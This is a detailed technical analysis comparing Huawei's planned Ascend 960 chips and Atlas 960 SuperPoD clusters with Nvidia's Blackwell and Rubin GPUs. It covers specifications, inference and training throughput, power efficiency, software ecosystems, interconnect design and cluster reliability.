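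Huawei's counterpart, *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), compares HiF4 with MXFP4 on models of 1, 8 and 30 billion parameters, the largest of which is a mixture of experts. The loss differed from that of a higher-precision version by at most about 1% with HiF4 and by about 1.5% with MXFP4.

A one percent gap can take a lot of extra training to close. In Nvidia's experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, the two formats differed by about one percentage point of loss, and closing that gap took the extra 36% of training text. By that rough measure, a lab that trained in HiF4 would lose a good part of the time it saved through faster arithmetic.

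The Ascend chips available for these experiments had no HiF4 circuits, so the researchers almost certainly emulated the format by rounding numbers to HiF4 values and multiplying them in higher precision. Emulation is a sound way to measure accuracy, but it can't measure speed. The 960 generation will be the first on which anyone can measure both together.

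## How the two chips compare with Nvidia's

The 960DT has as much memory as Rubin, the Nvidia GPU it will compete with in 2027, but half the memory bandwidth and about a ninth of the arithmetic speed. The 960PR has just under a quarter of Rubin's speed in FP4. Both Huawei chips are still planned, while Nvidia says that Rubin racks are already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and other cloud companies.

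### The specifications side by side

All arithmetic speeds in the table are dense, and the interconnect figures count traffic in both directions.

| | Release | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 0.3 PFLOPS | none | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.4 kW |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1.98 PFLOPS | none | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.7 kW |
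| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.1 kW |
| Nvidia Rubin | second half of 2026 | 17.5 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 1.8–2.3 kW (unofficial) |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 or 2028 | not final | 38 PFLOPS (estimate) | 256 GB (estimate) | 31 TB/s (estimate) | not final | not final |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | not disclosed |
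| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | not disclosed |

Rubin's specifications come from Nvidia's product page, except for its power figure, which comes from AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, a weak source. The Rubin Ultra figures are estimates by Epoch AI, and the Huawei figures come from ServerNews. The B300 is the strongest chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The table lists the version for eight-GPU servers; Nvidia rates the version in its large racks at 15 PFLOPS in FP4 and up to 1.4 kW.

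Halving Nvidia's sparse figures gives the dense ones for older chips such as the H200, whose advertised FP8 speed is 3.96 PFLOPS, but not for Rubin. Nvidia lists Rubin at 50 PFLOPS for FP4 inference, which is sparse, and 35 for FP4 training, which is dense. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives these as 5 and 3.5 times Blackwell's speed. Both ratios imply 10 PFLOPS for Blackwell, which is a dense figure, so the fivefold gain compares sparse with dense. Comparing Rubin's sparse figure with the 960DT's dense one would likewise make Rubin 12.5 times as fast in FP4, instead of 8.75 times.

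Huawei doesn't say whether its interconnect figures count one direction or both. Epoch AI infers that they count both, because Huawei put the 950's bandwidth at 2.5 times that of the 910C. The 910C can send about 0.4 TB/s and receive the same amount, and 2.5 times the combined 0.8 TB/s is the 2 TB/s that Huawei announced for the 950. Each 960 chip can therefore probably send 1.1 TB/s, compared with 1.5 TB/s for Rubin. At that speed, the slower of the two cache-transfer times estimated earlier, 23 milliseconds, is more likely than the faster one.

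Rubin's memory lead shrank in the autumn of 2026. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reports that Nvidia lowered the final memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and the interconnect bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. Arithmetic speed stayed the same. Amir's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) covers the same change. In eight-GPU servers, Nvidia also cut total memory to 2 TB and its bandwidth to 130 TB/s, or about 250 GB and 16 TB/s per GPU. Each Rubin in these servers has less memory than Huawei plans for the 960DT.

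Rubin Ultra's specifications are less certain. In March 2026 Nvidia showed it with four compute dies, twice as many as Rubin, and 1 TB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*. Memory has since become scarce. Nvidia has reportedly tested versions with as little as 192 GB (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*). *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Sherri Wang, 2026) describes a move from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of 8.

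Rubin Ultra's launch date is also in doubt. The research firm SemiAnalysis said in July that the rack designed for it would slip to 2028. Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact," but gave no details, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* (2026). Rubin is therefore the safer comparison for most of 2027.

### Close to Blackwell in memory, far behind in arithmetic

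The 960DT has the same amount of memory as the B300, with 20% more memory bandwidth and 22% more interconnect bandwidth. Its speed is only 44% of the B300's in FP8 and 30% in FP4. Its FP8 speed matches that of the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 from 2022.

The 960DT's lag behind Nvidia therefore depends on the specification. It will arrive more than four years after the first Nvidia chip to match its FP8 speed. Its memory bandwidth exceeds that of the B200, which arrived in late 2024. It will match the B300's memory capacity about a year and a half after that chip arrived.

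The next table applies the peak figures to the 40-billion-parameter example model. The prefill figures exclude attention and assume FP4, except on the H20 and H200, which have to use FP8. The last column assumes 2 GB of cache per user and a limit of 20 milliseconds per token.

| | Prefill of 100,000 tokens | Decode for one user | Users served together |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 27 s | 200 tokens/s | 30 |
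| H200 | 4 s | 240 tokens/s | 38 |
| B300 | 0.6 s | 400 tokens/s | 70 |
| Rubin | 0.23 s | 960 tokens/s | 134 |
| 960DT | 2 s | 480 tokens/s | 86 |
| 960PR | 1 s | 120 tokens/s | 14 |

On paper, the 960DT decodes faster than the B300 and serves 23% more users. Rubin decodes twice as fast for a single user but serves only 56% more users, because its memory is full at 134 users. Each of those users would get a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 20. In prefill, even the 960PR is slower than the B300, which will be about two years old when the 960PR arrives.

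The gap in arithmetic speed is clearer in training. The hypothetical FP8 run that would take 100,000 960DTs about a month would take about 11,400 Rubins the same time at the same utilisation.

Some gaps with Nvidia widened between generations and others narrowed. The following table shows Nvidia's figure divided by Huawei's. The 950DT figures are the roadmap specifications and the best published 16-bit speed, and the 960DT's 16-bit speed is the earlier estimate of about 1 PFLOPS.

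| Nvidia's lead | B300 over 950DT | Rubin over 960DT |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 4.1× | about 4× |
| FP8 speed | 4.5× | 8.75× |
| FP4 speed | 6.75× | 8.75× |
| Memory | 2× | 1× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2× | 2× |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 0.9× | 1.4× |

Nvidia almost quadrupled FP8 speed from the B300 to Rubin, while Huawei plans to double its own. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's gain was smaller and the gap between the two companies barely changed. A lab that trains entirely in 16 bits would see about half the gap of one that trains in FP8, though a lab with Rubins has good reason to move to shorter formats. The ratio of Nvidia's memory bandwidth to Huawei's is the same as in the previous generation only because Nvidia lowered Rubin's bandwidth. At the original 22 TB/s, Nvidia's lead would have grown to 2.3 times.

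### Two ways to split prefill from decode

Nvidia once planned a chip much like the 960PR. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a prefill GPU with 128 GB of GDDR7 graphics memory and about 2 TB/s of bandwidth. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* reports that adding CPX chips to a Rubin rack would have raised its FP4 speed from 3.6 to almost 8 EFLOPS. The rack would have held 144 CPX chips, so each would have added about 30 PFLOPS. If that is a sparse figure and the ratio of dense to sparse speed was the same as Rubin's, each chip's dense speed was about 21 PFLOPS, 2.6 times the 960PR's.

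Nvidia seems to have dropped or postponed the CPX chip. Its current product page lists five kinds of rack for the Rubin platform, and none is for CPX. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* names three chips that do the main computing: the Rubin GPU, a general-purpose processor called Vera, and the Groq 3.

The Groq 3 specialises in fast inference and is nearly the opposite of CPX. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists it with 500 MB of memory at 150 TB/s and 1.2 PFLOPS in FP8. The memory is SRAM, which is very fast because it sits on the processor itself, but it takes up a lot of silicon. One Groq 3 can read its memory almost 16 times as fast as a 960DT, but holding the 20 GB example model would take 40 of them, with no room left for any user's cache. Nvidia sells them in racks that work alongside Rubin GPUs.

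Nvidia has therefore added a special chip for decode, while Huawei has added one for prefill. The ratio of computing power to memory bandwidth in their main chips may explain the difference. Rubin can do about 1,820 FP4 operations per byte of memory traffic, compared with 417 for the 960DT and 3,330 for the 960PR. Rubin already has plenty of computing power for prefill and has most to gain from answering individual users faster. Huawei has less computing power to spare and limited access to fast memory, so a prefill chip that doesn't use fast memory addresses both shortages.

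Nvidia's customers can also use its Dynamo software to split the stages across ordinary GPUs. A cheaper Nvidia option for prefill is the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a workstation and server card. Epoch AI compares it with the 950PR because both have 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and suspects that American labs may already use it for prefill. The 960PR would have four times the card's FP4 speed and one and a half times its bandwidth, so Huawei could have the stronger low-cost prefill chip in late 2027 unless Nvidia brings back CPX or something like it.

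### How much of the peak a chip delivers

There are no independent tests of either 960 chip, and few of any Ascend chip. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Its specifications implied about 80%, so it reached about three-quarters of its expected performance relative to the H100. If the 960DT fell equally short against Rubin, Rubin's FP8 lead would be nearly 12-fold instead of 8.75-fold. But the test used an older chip with older software, so this is at best a rough guide.

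MiniMax's claim is more favorable to Huawei. Downing reports that the company's M4 model, at 1,589 tokens a second per 950DT, matches the speed of rival models on Nvidia's GB300, the rack version of the B300. The GB300 has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth, so equal speed would be impressive with the same model, but the models differ, and MiniMax designed M4 to need less memory.

The GB300's speed also depends heavily on its software. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, measured 1,920 tokens a second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at the same speed per user. MiniMax's result is 83% of the lower figure and 17% of the higher one. The models differ, so neither percentage is a fair comparison of the chips, but a claim to match "the GB300" means little without details of the software and settings. A useful test would run one open model on both chips, with the same prompts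 and speed per user, after engineers had tuned the software for each chip.

### Power per operation

Huawei hasn't published the power consumption of either 960 chip. The best guide is the Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) gives the card's power as 600 W, which works out to 2.6 trillion FP4 operations per second per watt, compared with about 12 trillion for Nvidia's B300.

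Nvidia's product page for Rubin describes a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 GPUs and a total dense FP4 speed of 1,400 EFLOPS. That works out to 14 trillion operations a second per watt, more than five times the Atlas 350's figure, even though Nvidia's power total has to cover the rest of the site's equipment and Huawei's covers only the card.

The 960 chips should improve somewhat on the Atlas 350, but Epoch AI expects SMIC to make them on the same process, which limits the gain. If the 960DT were no more efficient than the Atlas 350, its 4 PFLOPS would require about 1.5 kW. Matching one Rubin's arithmetic would take 8.75 of these chips and about 13 kW, compared with 2.5 kW for a Rubin and its share of the data center. Matching its memory bandwidth would take only two chips and 3 kW. The power penalty for using Huawei's chips is therefore severe in training and prefill but modest in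 decode.

Huawei's earlier CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the 910Cs, had a smaller energy penalty in 16-bit arithmetic. It uses about four times the power of a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. It has about 1.7 times the arithmetic speed, so each operation takes about 2.4 times as much energy. Tom's Hardware considers this acceptable in China, where energy is abundant and advanced chips are not. A data center with a fixed power supply can do less computing in total with less efficient chips.

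### CANN and CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. It includes a programming language based on C++, compilers, and libraries of routines for common jobs such as matrix multiplication. Nvidia released it in 2007, and much AI software is written for it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018.

Most developers never write CUDA code, because they use tools such as PyTorch, which call Nvidia's libraries. Huawei is adapting PyTorch, the Triton programming language and the vLLM serving program to Ascend, so a company that runs a popular open model may notice little difference. A lab that invents new kinds of attention has to write its own chip routines, called kernels, and rewriting and tuning them for Ascend takes skilled people a long time.

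Huawei has tried to make it easier to move code from Nvidia's chips with CANN Next, a version of its CANN software that brings CUDA-like programming to the 950PR. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* reports that Chinese technology companies plan to use the chip more widely as a result. Epoch AI notes that Huawei devoted chip area to the 950's Nvidia-style threads even as it shrank the dies. The similarity makes code easier to move but doesn't make it fast, because the best layout of data in memory still differs between the two designs.

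Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel, who benchmarked the 950PR, call Huawei's software ecosystem mature. They may disagree partly because they have different uses in mind. In 2025, DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Ascend chips but kept using them for inference, which suggests that software can be good enough to run finished models well before it is good enough to train new ones.

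Epoch AI also says Huawei could catch up by learning from the AI labs that use its chips, as Nvidia does. Frontier labs push Nvidia's chips to their limits and find weaknesses, and Nvidia then fixes its software and adjusts its next chip. Chinese labs short of computing power have a strong incentive to help Huawei in the same way, and they may share more about their models than American labs do.

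Rubin includes one such adjustment that doesn't appear in a table of peak speeds. In a mixture-of-experts model, a program constantly switches from one expert's weights to another's. On Blackwell, each switch meant rewriting a small record in memory and waiting before the next load. On Rubin, the program can pass the location of the new weights directly, which speeds up decode when there are few users, according to SemiAnalysis' *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 inference*.

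### Is the gap growing?

In the best-known estimate of a widening gap, from December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations found that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. The Council used total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed in TFLOPS by the number of bits in the number format used. A chip's TPP usually stays the same when it switches to a shorter, faster format, so TPP can be used to compare chips designed for different formats.

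The 910C scores about 12,500 and the B300 between 54,000 and 60,000, depending on the version, so Nvidia's chip scores 4.3 to 4.8 times as high. For 2027, the Ascend 960 as then planned scores 16,000 and Rubin 140,000, or 8.75 times as high. To score seventeen times as high as the Ascend 960, Nvidia's chip would have to reach about 272,000. That fits Rubin Ultra with four compute dies, so the Council was probably using that chip in its comparison.

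Epoch AI's 2026 analysis reaches almost the same number with a different calculation. It starts with a 6.75-fold gap (the B300's 13.5 PFLOPS divided by the 950's 2) and projects a gap of about 17.5-fold in 2027. The 2027 figure equals Rubin's 35 PFLOPS divided by the 950's 2, so it compares Rubin with the 950. Epoch AI's table of Huawei machines still dates the Ascend 960 system to the fourth quarter of 2027.

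Huawei's new dates weaken both estimates. The table below compares each company's fastest launched chip, assuming that Huawei keeps its dates and meets its announced specifications. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of Rubin Ultra's speed, half that figure for its FP8 speed, and the figures ServerNews reported for the Ascend 970.

| | Nvidia | Huawei | Gap in FP4 | Gap in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
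| Mid-2026 | B300 | 950PR | 6.75× | 4.5× |
| End of 2026 | Rubin | 950DT | 17.5× | 17.5× |
| First quarter of 2027 | Rubin | 960DT | 8.75× | 8.75× |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Rubin | 960PR | 4.4× | 8.75× |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra | 970 | 2.7× | 5.3× |

The gap widens when Nvidia launches a new generation and narrows when Huawei does. In FP8, it settles at about twice its mid-2026 level for 2027, while in FP4 it falls below its mid-2026 level once the 960PR arrives. Epoch AI expected the 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to come close to the B200's peak speed. The 960PR would come close more than a year earlier, with 8 PFLOPS to the B200's 9, but only in FP4 and with less than a third of the B200's memory bandwidth.

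The 2028 row could soon be out of date, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship its next generation, Feynman, that year, with stacked layers of logic made on a much more advanced process. Huawei doesn't plan to stack logic in an Ascend chip until 2030. TSMC's process for Rubin already fits about twice as many transistors into a given area as SMIC's best, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last through 2030. Huawei must get most of its gains from larger dies or more dies per chip, which Nvidia can also use.

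Comparing the chips by launch date also makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. Epoch AI treats the 960 as Huawei's main chip for 2028, which is reasonable if large numbers arrive well after the launch. On that basis, it puts Rubin Ultra 9 to 18 times ahead in FP4. For a customer who can get only 950DTs for most of 2027, Rubin remains 17.5 times ahead.

Those who see the gap narrowing are usually comparing whole systems. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that "the effective gap is narrowing" because of advanced packaging, optical networks and the joint design of hardware and software. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) describes a similar strategy among Chinese chipmakers in general.

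SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives the calculation behind this view. Each 910C is about a third as fast as a Blackwell GPU, but Huawei's machine has 384 chips, 5.3 times as many as the 72 in Nvidia's rack, so the whole machine is almost twice as fast. How far adding chips can make up for slower ones is disputed. Chris McGuire, who worked on the question at the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that there is "a big question of how much you can aggregate chips together".

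The same calculation is less favorable for the new chips. With 5.3 times as many 960DTs as Rubins, a Huawei system would have 61% of the Nvidia system's FP8 or FP4 speed, but about 1.3 times its 16-bit speed and 2.7 times its memory bandwidth. To match the FP8 or FP4 speed of a 72-GPU Rubin rack, Huawei would need 630 chips. They would draw perhaps 950 kW by the earlier estimate, compared with about 180 kW for the Rubin rack and its share of the data center. Matching the rack's memory bandwidth would take 144 chips and about 220 kW.

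## The clusters the chips are built for

Huawei compensates for Nvidia's faster chips by linking more of its own. By specification, nine 960DTs match one Rubin GPU in FP8, but they can replace it only if the job divides into parts that each chip can do mostly alone, the links between chips are fast, failures are rare and electricity is plentiful.

### Which work divides well

In the September paper *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, the HiSilicon scientist Liao Heng sets out the theory behind Huawei's machines (Liao, 2026). The paper starts from bulk synchronous parallel (BSP), a model of parallel computing that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1990. In each step, the processors work on their own data, exchange results, and wait at a barrier until the exchange is complete and the next step can begin.

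time per step = slowest processor's computation + data exchanged ÷ network speed + cost of the barrier

Adding chips shortens only the computing time. Suppose a step on 1,000 chips takes 9 seconds of computing and 1 second of exchanging data. With 10,000 chips, the computing takes 0.9 seconds, but if the exchange still takes 1 second, the machine is only 5.3 times as fast.

Liao's test for a job is whether it splits into smaller jobs of the same kind that exchange little data. Matrix multiplication splits easily this way, because doubling the edge of a block of the matrix requires eight times as much arithmetic but moves only four times as much data, so large blocks keep a chip busy between exchanges. Searches through networks with no natural clusters do not split this way, and neither do calculations in which each step depends on the last, so Liao advises keeping them inside one SuperPoD.

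He rates both AI training and inference a very strong fit. This is only partly right for decode, because each token depends on those before it. Adding chips can shorten the time per token, but only until the delay in communication between them accounts for most of that time. The 40-billion-parameter example model has 48 layers, and splitting every layer across chips usually requires two exchanges per layer. At 2 microseconds each, the exchanges add about 0.2 milliseconds per token. Eight 960DTs would then serve one user about 4.6 times as fast as one chip, and 64 would be only about nine times as fast.

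### UnifiedBus and Peerium

In a conventional cluster, chips inside a server communicate over one kind of link and servers over another, so hardware and software have to repackage data at the boundary. UnifiedBus uses a single protocol for both. Huawei calls the wider architecture Peerium, which combines shared memory addressing, peer-to-peer links and nested parallel steps.

With shared memory addressing, any chip can address every byte of memory in the machine. A chip can read another chip's memory with an ordinary load instruction, so software doesn't have to send a message and wait for a reply. Liao says this cuts a round trip from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds.

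That 100-nanosecond round trip is possible only between chips at most 10 metres apart, even with no switch on the way, because light takes about 5 nanoseconds to cross a metre of optical fibre. For whole machines, Huawei's figures are 3 microseconds for the Atlas 950 (凤凰网科技, *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署*, 2026) and 2 microseconds at best for the new 960 machine (ifeng). In 2025 Xu said the links had a range of over 200 metres, and light takes 2 microseconds to travel that far and back. Huawei therefore has little room left to reduce the delay in a machine that fills a hall.

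A chip also reads other chips' memory more slowly than its own, even though they share addresses. A 960DT can read its own memory at 9.6 TB/s but can probably receive only about 1.1 TB/s from other chips.

Because the components are linked as equals, any of them can start a transfer. In most computers, a general-purpose processor directs the AI chips and the storage, and it becomes a bottleneck as the machine grows. Huawei said at its September conference that data from a pool of SSDs makes five hops through memory and network hardware to reach an AI chip in a conventional design, but only one with the OceanStor M900, its new storage system for KV caches. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) also reports the company's claim that this more than halves the delay.

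In plain BSP, one barrier for a million chips would be as slow as the farthest chip. Liao addresses this by nesting small BSP machines inside larger ones, each with its own barrier. Chips that share a single matrix multiplication synchronise many times per layer, so they should be neighbours. Groups that hold successive layers pass results along less often and can sit in different racks. Groups that train copies of the model on different text combine their gradients once per training step, so they can be in different halls.

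Liao acknowledges that AI labs already arrange their training this way by hand. Valiant himself published a nested version of BSP in 2011, and Nvidia's GPUs can read each other's memory within a rack. Huawei's more distinctive claim is that one protocol can connect thousands of chips, along with storage and ordinary processors, and that no layer needs a master.

Liao's paper may also explain why the 2025 roadmap doubled the 960's interconnect ports but raised its bandwidth by only a tenth. More ports allow a larger group of chips to be connected with only one switch between any two, even if each port is slower. The number of chips that one chip can reach this way is roughly its own ports multiplied by the switch's. A chip with 16 ports, each leading to a different 256-port switch, could reach about 4,000 others.

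### The Atlas 960E and near-packaged optics

Huawei launched the Atlas 960E SuperPoD at the September conference. It links up to 4,096 NPUs and delivers 8 EFLOPS in FP8 and 16 EFLOPS in FP4, according to the company's release (Huawei, 2026). The machine uses the 960DT, since 4,096 of those chips at 4 PFLOPS each would deliver 16.4 EFLOPS, which matches the FP4 figure. The same number of 960PRs, at 8 PFLOPS each, would deliver almost 33 EFLOPS.

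Its main novelty is how the chips connect. Electrical signals fade as they travel through copper wire, and faster signals fade over shorter distances. Xu said in 2025 that copper could connect two cabinets at most. For longer distances, data centers turn the signal into light, usually in a pluggable module on the front panel of a server or switch. A technician can easily replace the module, but the electrical signal has to cross the circuit board to reach it.

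董 and 白 (2026) explain in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* that near-packaged optics moves the conversion to within a few centimetres of the chip. Liao puts the loss on a fully electrical path at more than 20 decibels, so less than 1% of the signal's power arrives. Near-packaged optics removes 9 to 11 of those decibels, so roughly ten times as much power gets through. Co-packaged optics, which puts the converter inside the chip's package, would save only about 3 decibels more. Liao says Huawei's choice costs over 40% less and lets technicians replace a converter as a single module.

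Huawei's converter, Hi-ONE, carries 7.2 terabits a second over 36 lanes and has a built-in light source. The 960E contains 5,500 of them in place of 48,000 conventional modules of 800 gigabits each. Both give a total capacity of about 39 petabits a second. The 4,096 chips can together send about 36 petabits a second, but an optical link needs a converter at both ends, so 5,500 converters can't serve every link, and some of the shorter ones must use copper or other optics. Huawei says the design uses copper for short distances and optics for long ones.

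Huawei says the change saves more than 550 kW, or about 134 W per chip. If the 960DT draws 1.5 kW, as estimated earlier, the chips alone need about 6.3 MW, and the saving is about 9% of that. Huawei also says the machine runs twice as long without a fault. Fewer parts mean fewer failures, but each failed Hi-ONE takes out nine times as much capacity as a failed module, so the reliability gain depends heavily on how well the system routes around it.

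Optics also lets the racks stand farther apart. Liao argues that floor space is cheap, while cooling a rack that draws a megawatt is hard, and Huawei's less efficient chips produce a lot of heat for the computing they do.

### How the 960E relates to the 15,488-chip machine

In 2025 Xu announced a much larger Atlas 960 SuperPoD, with 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets covering 2,200 square metres. Its announced 60 EFLOPS in FP4 and 4,460 TB of memory match the combined totals for that many 960DTs.

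The larger machine was still in the news in September 2026. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) gives the same number of chips, cabinets and square metres as Xu. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) mentions 15,488-chip clusters and 120 EFLOPS, twice the 2025 figure. The new total appears to assume FP4 on the 960PR, since 15,488 chips at 8 PFLOPS each would give 124 EFLOPS. A sparse figure for the 960DT would give the same result, but Huawei's other totals are consistent with dense speeds.

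| | Chips | Chip that fits the totals | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 960DT | 8 EFLOPS | 16 EFLOPS | about 1,180 TB |
| Atlas 960, 2025 plan | 15,488 | Ascend 960, now the 960DT | 30 EFLOPS | 60 EFLOPS | 4,460 TB |
| Atlas 960, 120 EFLOPS version | 15,488 | 960PR | about 31 EFLOPS | about 124 EFLOPS | about 2,970 TB |

Except for the number of chips, the last row is calculated from the 960PR's specifications. Such a machine would be strong at prefill but poorly suited to decode or training, so its 120 EFLOPS doesn't represent the Atlas 960's performance in general.

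Huawei hasn't said whether the 960E replaces the larger machine or will be offered alongside it, and the names don't make this clear. The company's English release uses "Atlas 960E", while Chinese reports such as 杨's *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* (2026) call the 4,096-chip machine the Ascend 960 SuperPoD. 李 gives 4,096 chips as the maximum size of that SuperPoD, which suggests a replacement.

Xu announced the Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips, but the one Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 in 16 cabinets, with 8,192 as the stated maximum. Huawei now describes the 960E as four times the size of its predecessor, which is true of the 1,024-chip version. The 960E is half the size of the Atlas 950 that Xu announced. Given this precedent, buyers should probably treat 15,488 chips as a maximum that Huawei may never build.

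Reports also differ on when the machines go on sale. 李 gives the second quarter of 2027 for an air-cooled 960 SuperPoD and the third quarter for a liquid-cooled one, while Wallstreetcn reported each a quarter later. The 960E is fully liquid-cooled, so it's due in the third or fourth quarter, well after the 960DT.

### What exists and what is a design limit

Huawei calls a group of linked SuperPoDs a SuperCluster. Its SuperCluster figures range from those for machines in use to limits shown on a diagram. Headlines about a million chips refer to those limits.

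| System | NPUs | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 1,024 as shown, 8,192 at most | on sale |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 256,000 | in deployment |
| Atlas 960 system with near-packaged optics | up to 4,096 | in testing |
| Atlas 960E SuperCluster | up to 512,000 | design limit |
| The same with a multi-rail network | up to one million | design limit |

Huawei gave the status of the SuperCluster and the Atlas 960 system in its Peerium announcement. A later release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz, describes the 256,000-card cluster as "being deployed and tested", so it may have been far from complete.

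For comparison, Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture designed to make 1 million AI chips work* cites Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips at Elon Musk's AI company. Huawei's cluster would have more chips but less computing power. At 0.92 PFLOPS per 950DT, it would reach about 236 EFLOPS in FP8, while Colossus would reach about 400 EFLOPS even if all its Nvidia chips were only as fast as the H100.

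Huawei's design limits are 32,000 chips with one network, or plane, and 512,000 with four parallel planes. These figures fit the limits of a two-tier Clos network, in which chips connect to lower switches and every lower switch connects to every upper one. With *k* ports per switch, such a network can link *k*²/2 chips, or 32,768 with 256 ports. Splitting each port into four slower ones gives 1,024 ports per switch and raises the limit to 524,288 chips, each connected to all four planes. These limits are for how many chips can be connected, not how efficiently a model would train on them.

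Liao told journalists that the size of 256,000 was "not an arbitrary number". He said the machine's memory capacity roughly matches the models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters that Chinese labs plan to train. He also cited electricity. China plans data centers around its power grid, and he called about 200,000 chips a relatively conservative number for one campus.

The memory argument is weak because even the largest of these models needs only about 640 TB plus room for activations, while 256,000 chips with 96 GB each have about 24,600 TB in total.

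Training time is a better reason for the cluster's size. The hypothetical FP8 run from the section on the 960DT would take about 25 days on the cluster, or more than six months with four times the active parameters and twice the text. The electricity argument is also plausible. At the Atlas 350's 600 W per card, 256,000 cards would draw about 154 MW before cooling and other equipment. The same number of 960DTs might need about 390 MW.

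### Utilisation and failures

Huawei has published no measured results for the Atlas 960E or for training on 100,000 or more of its chips. Its best-known figure comes from a simulation by its own laboratory. *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出* (黄, 2026) reports that a 100,000-chip cluster of roughly 4,000-chip SuperPoDs would achieve 2.75 times the utilisation (the share of peak arithmetic speed that training uses) of one built from eight-chip servers.

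The 2.75-fold gain is hard to reconcile with Huawei's claim that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. If communication takes 40% of the time, removing all of it makes training only 1.67 times as fast. A 2.75-fold gain would require communication to take 64% of the time, unless the larger SuperPoDs also reduced other losses, such as the time chips spend waiting for others to finish.

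At the same conference, another Huawei executive, Yang Chaobin, gave a smaller gain for 100,000-chip clusters, from 20% to 35%, according to 李. This 1.75-fold increase would fit if UnifiedBus removed or hid nearly all of a 43% share, so even the smaller claim is ambitious.

In 2025, Xu projected that the 15,488-chip Atlas 960 would train models 3.2 times as fast as the 8,192-chip Atlas 950. The Atlas 960 would have 1.9 times as many chips, each twice as fast, so perfect scaling would give 3.8 times, and his lower figure allows for some loss from scale. For inference he projected a 4.1-fold gain, slightly more than the added computing speed alone would give, perhaps because the newer chip's memory bandwidth more than doubles.

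Failures are the other threat to large clusters, because losing one chip can stop a whole training run. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 GPUs, the run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. Meta's analysis attributed only about 8% of the interruptions to network switches and cables, although 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, blames the conventional way of linking servers. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused far more, and a better interconnect would not prevent those.

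At Meta's rate, a 100,000-chip cluster would fail about 48 times a day. Huawei's cloud business claims to recover from a failure within 10 minutes. If every failure stopped the whole run for that long, the cluster would lose a third of its time. Replacing strong chips with many weaker ones increases the lost time unless each chip fails less often or the others can keep running when one fails.

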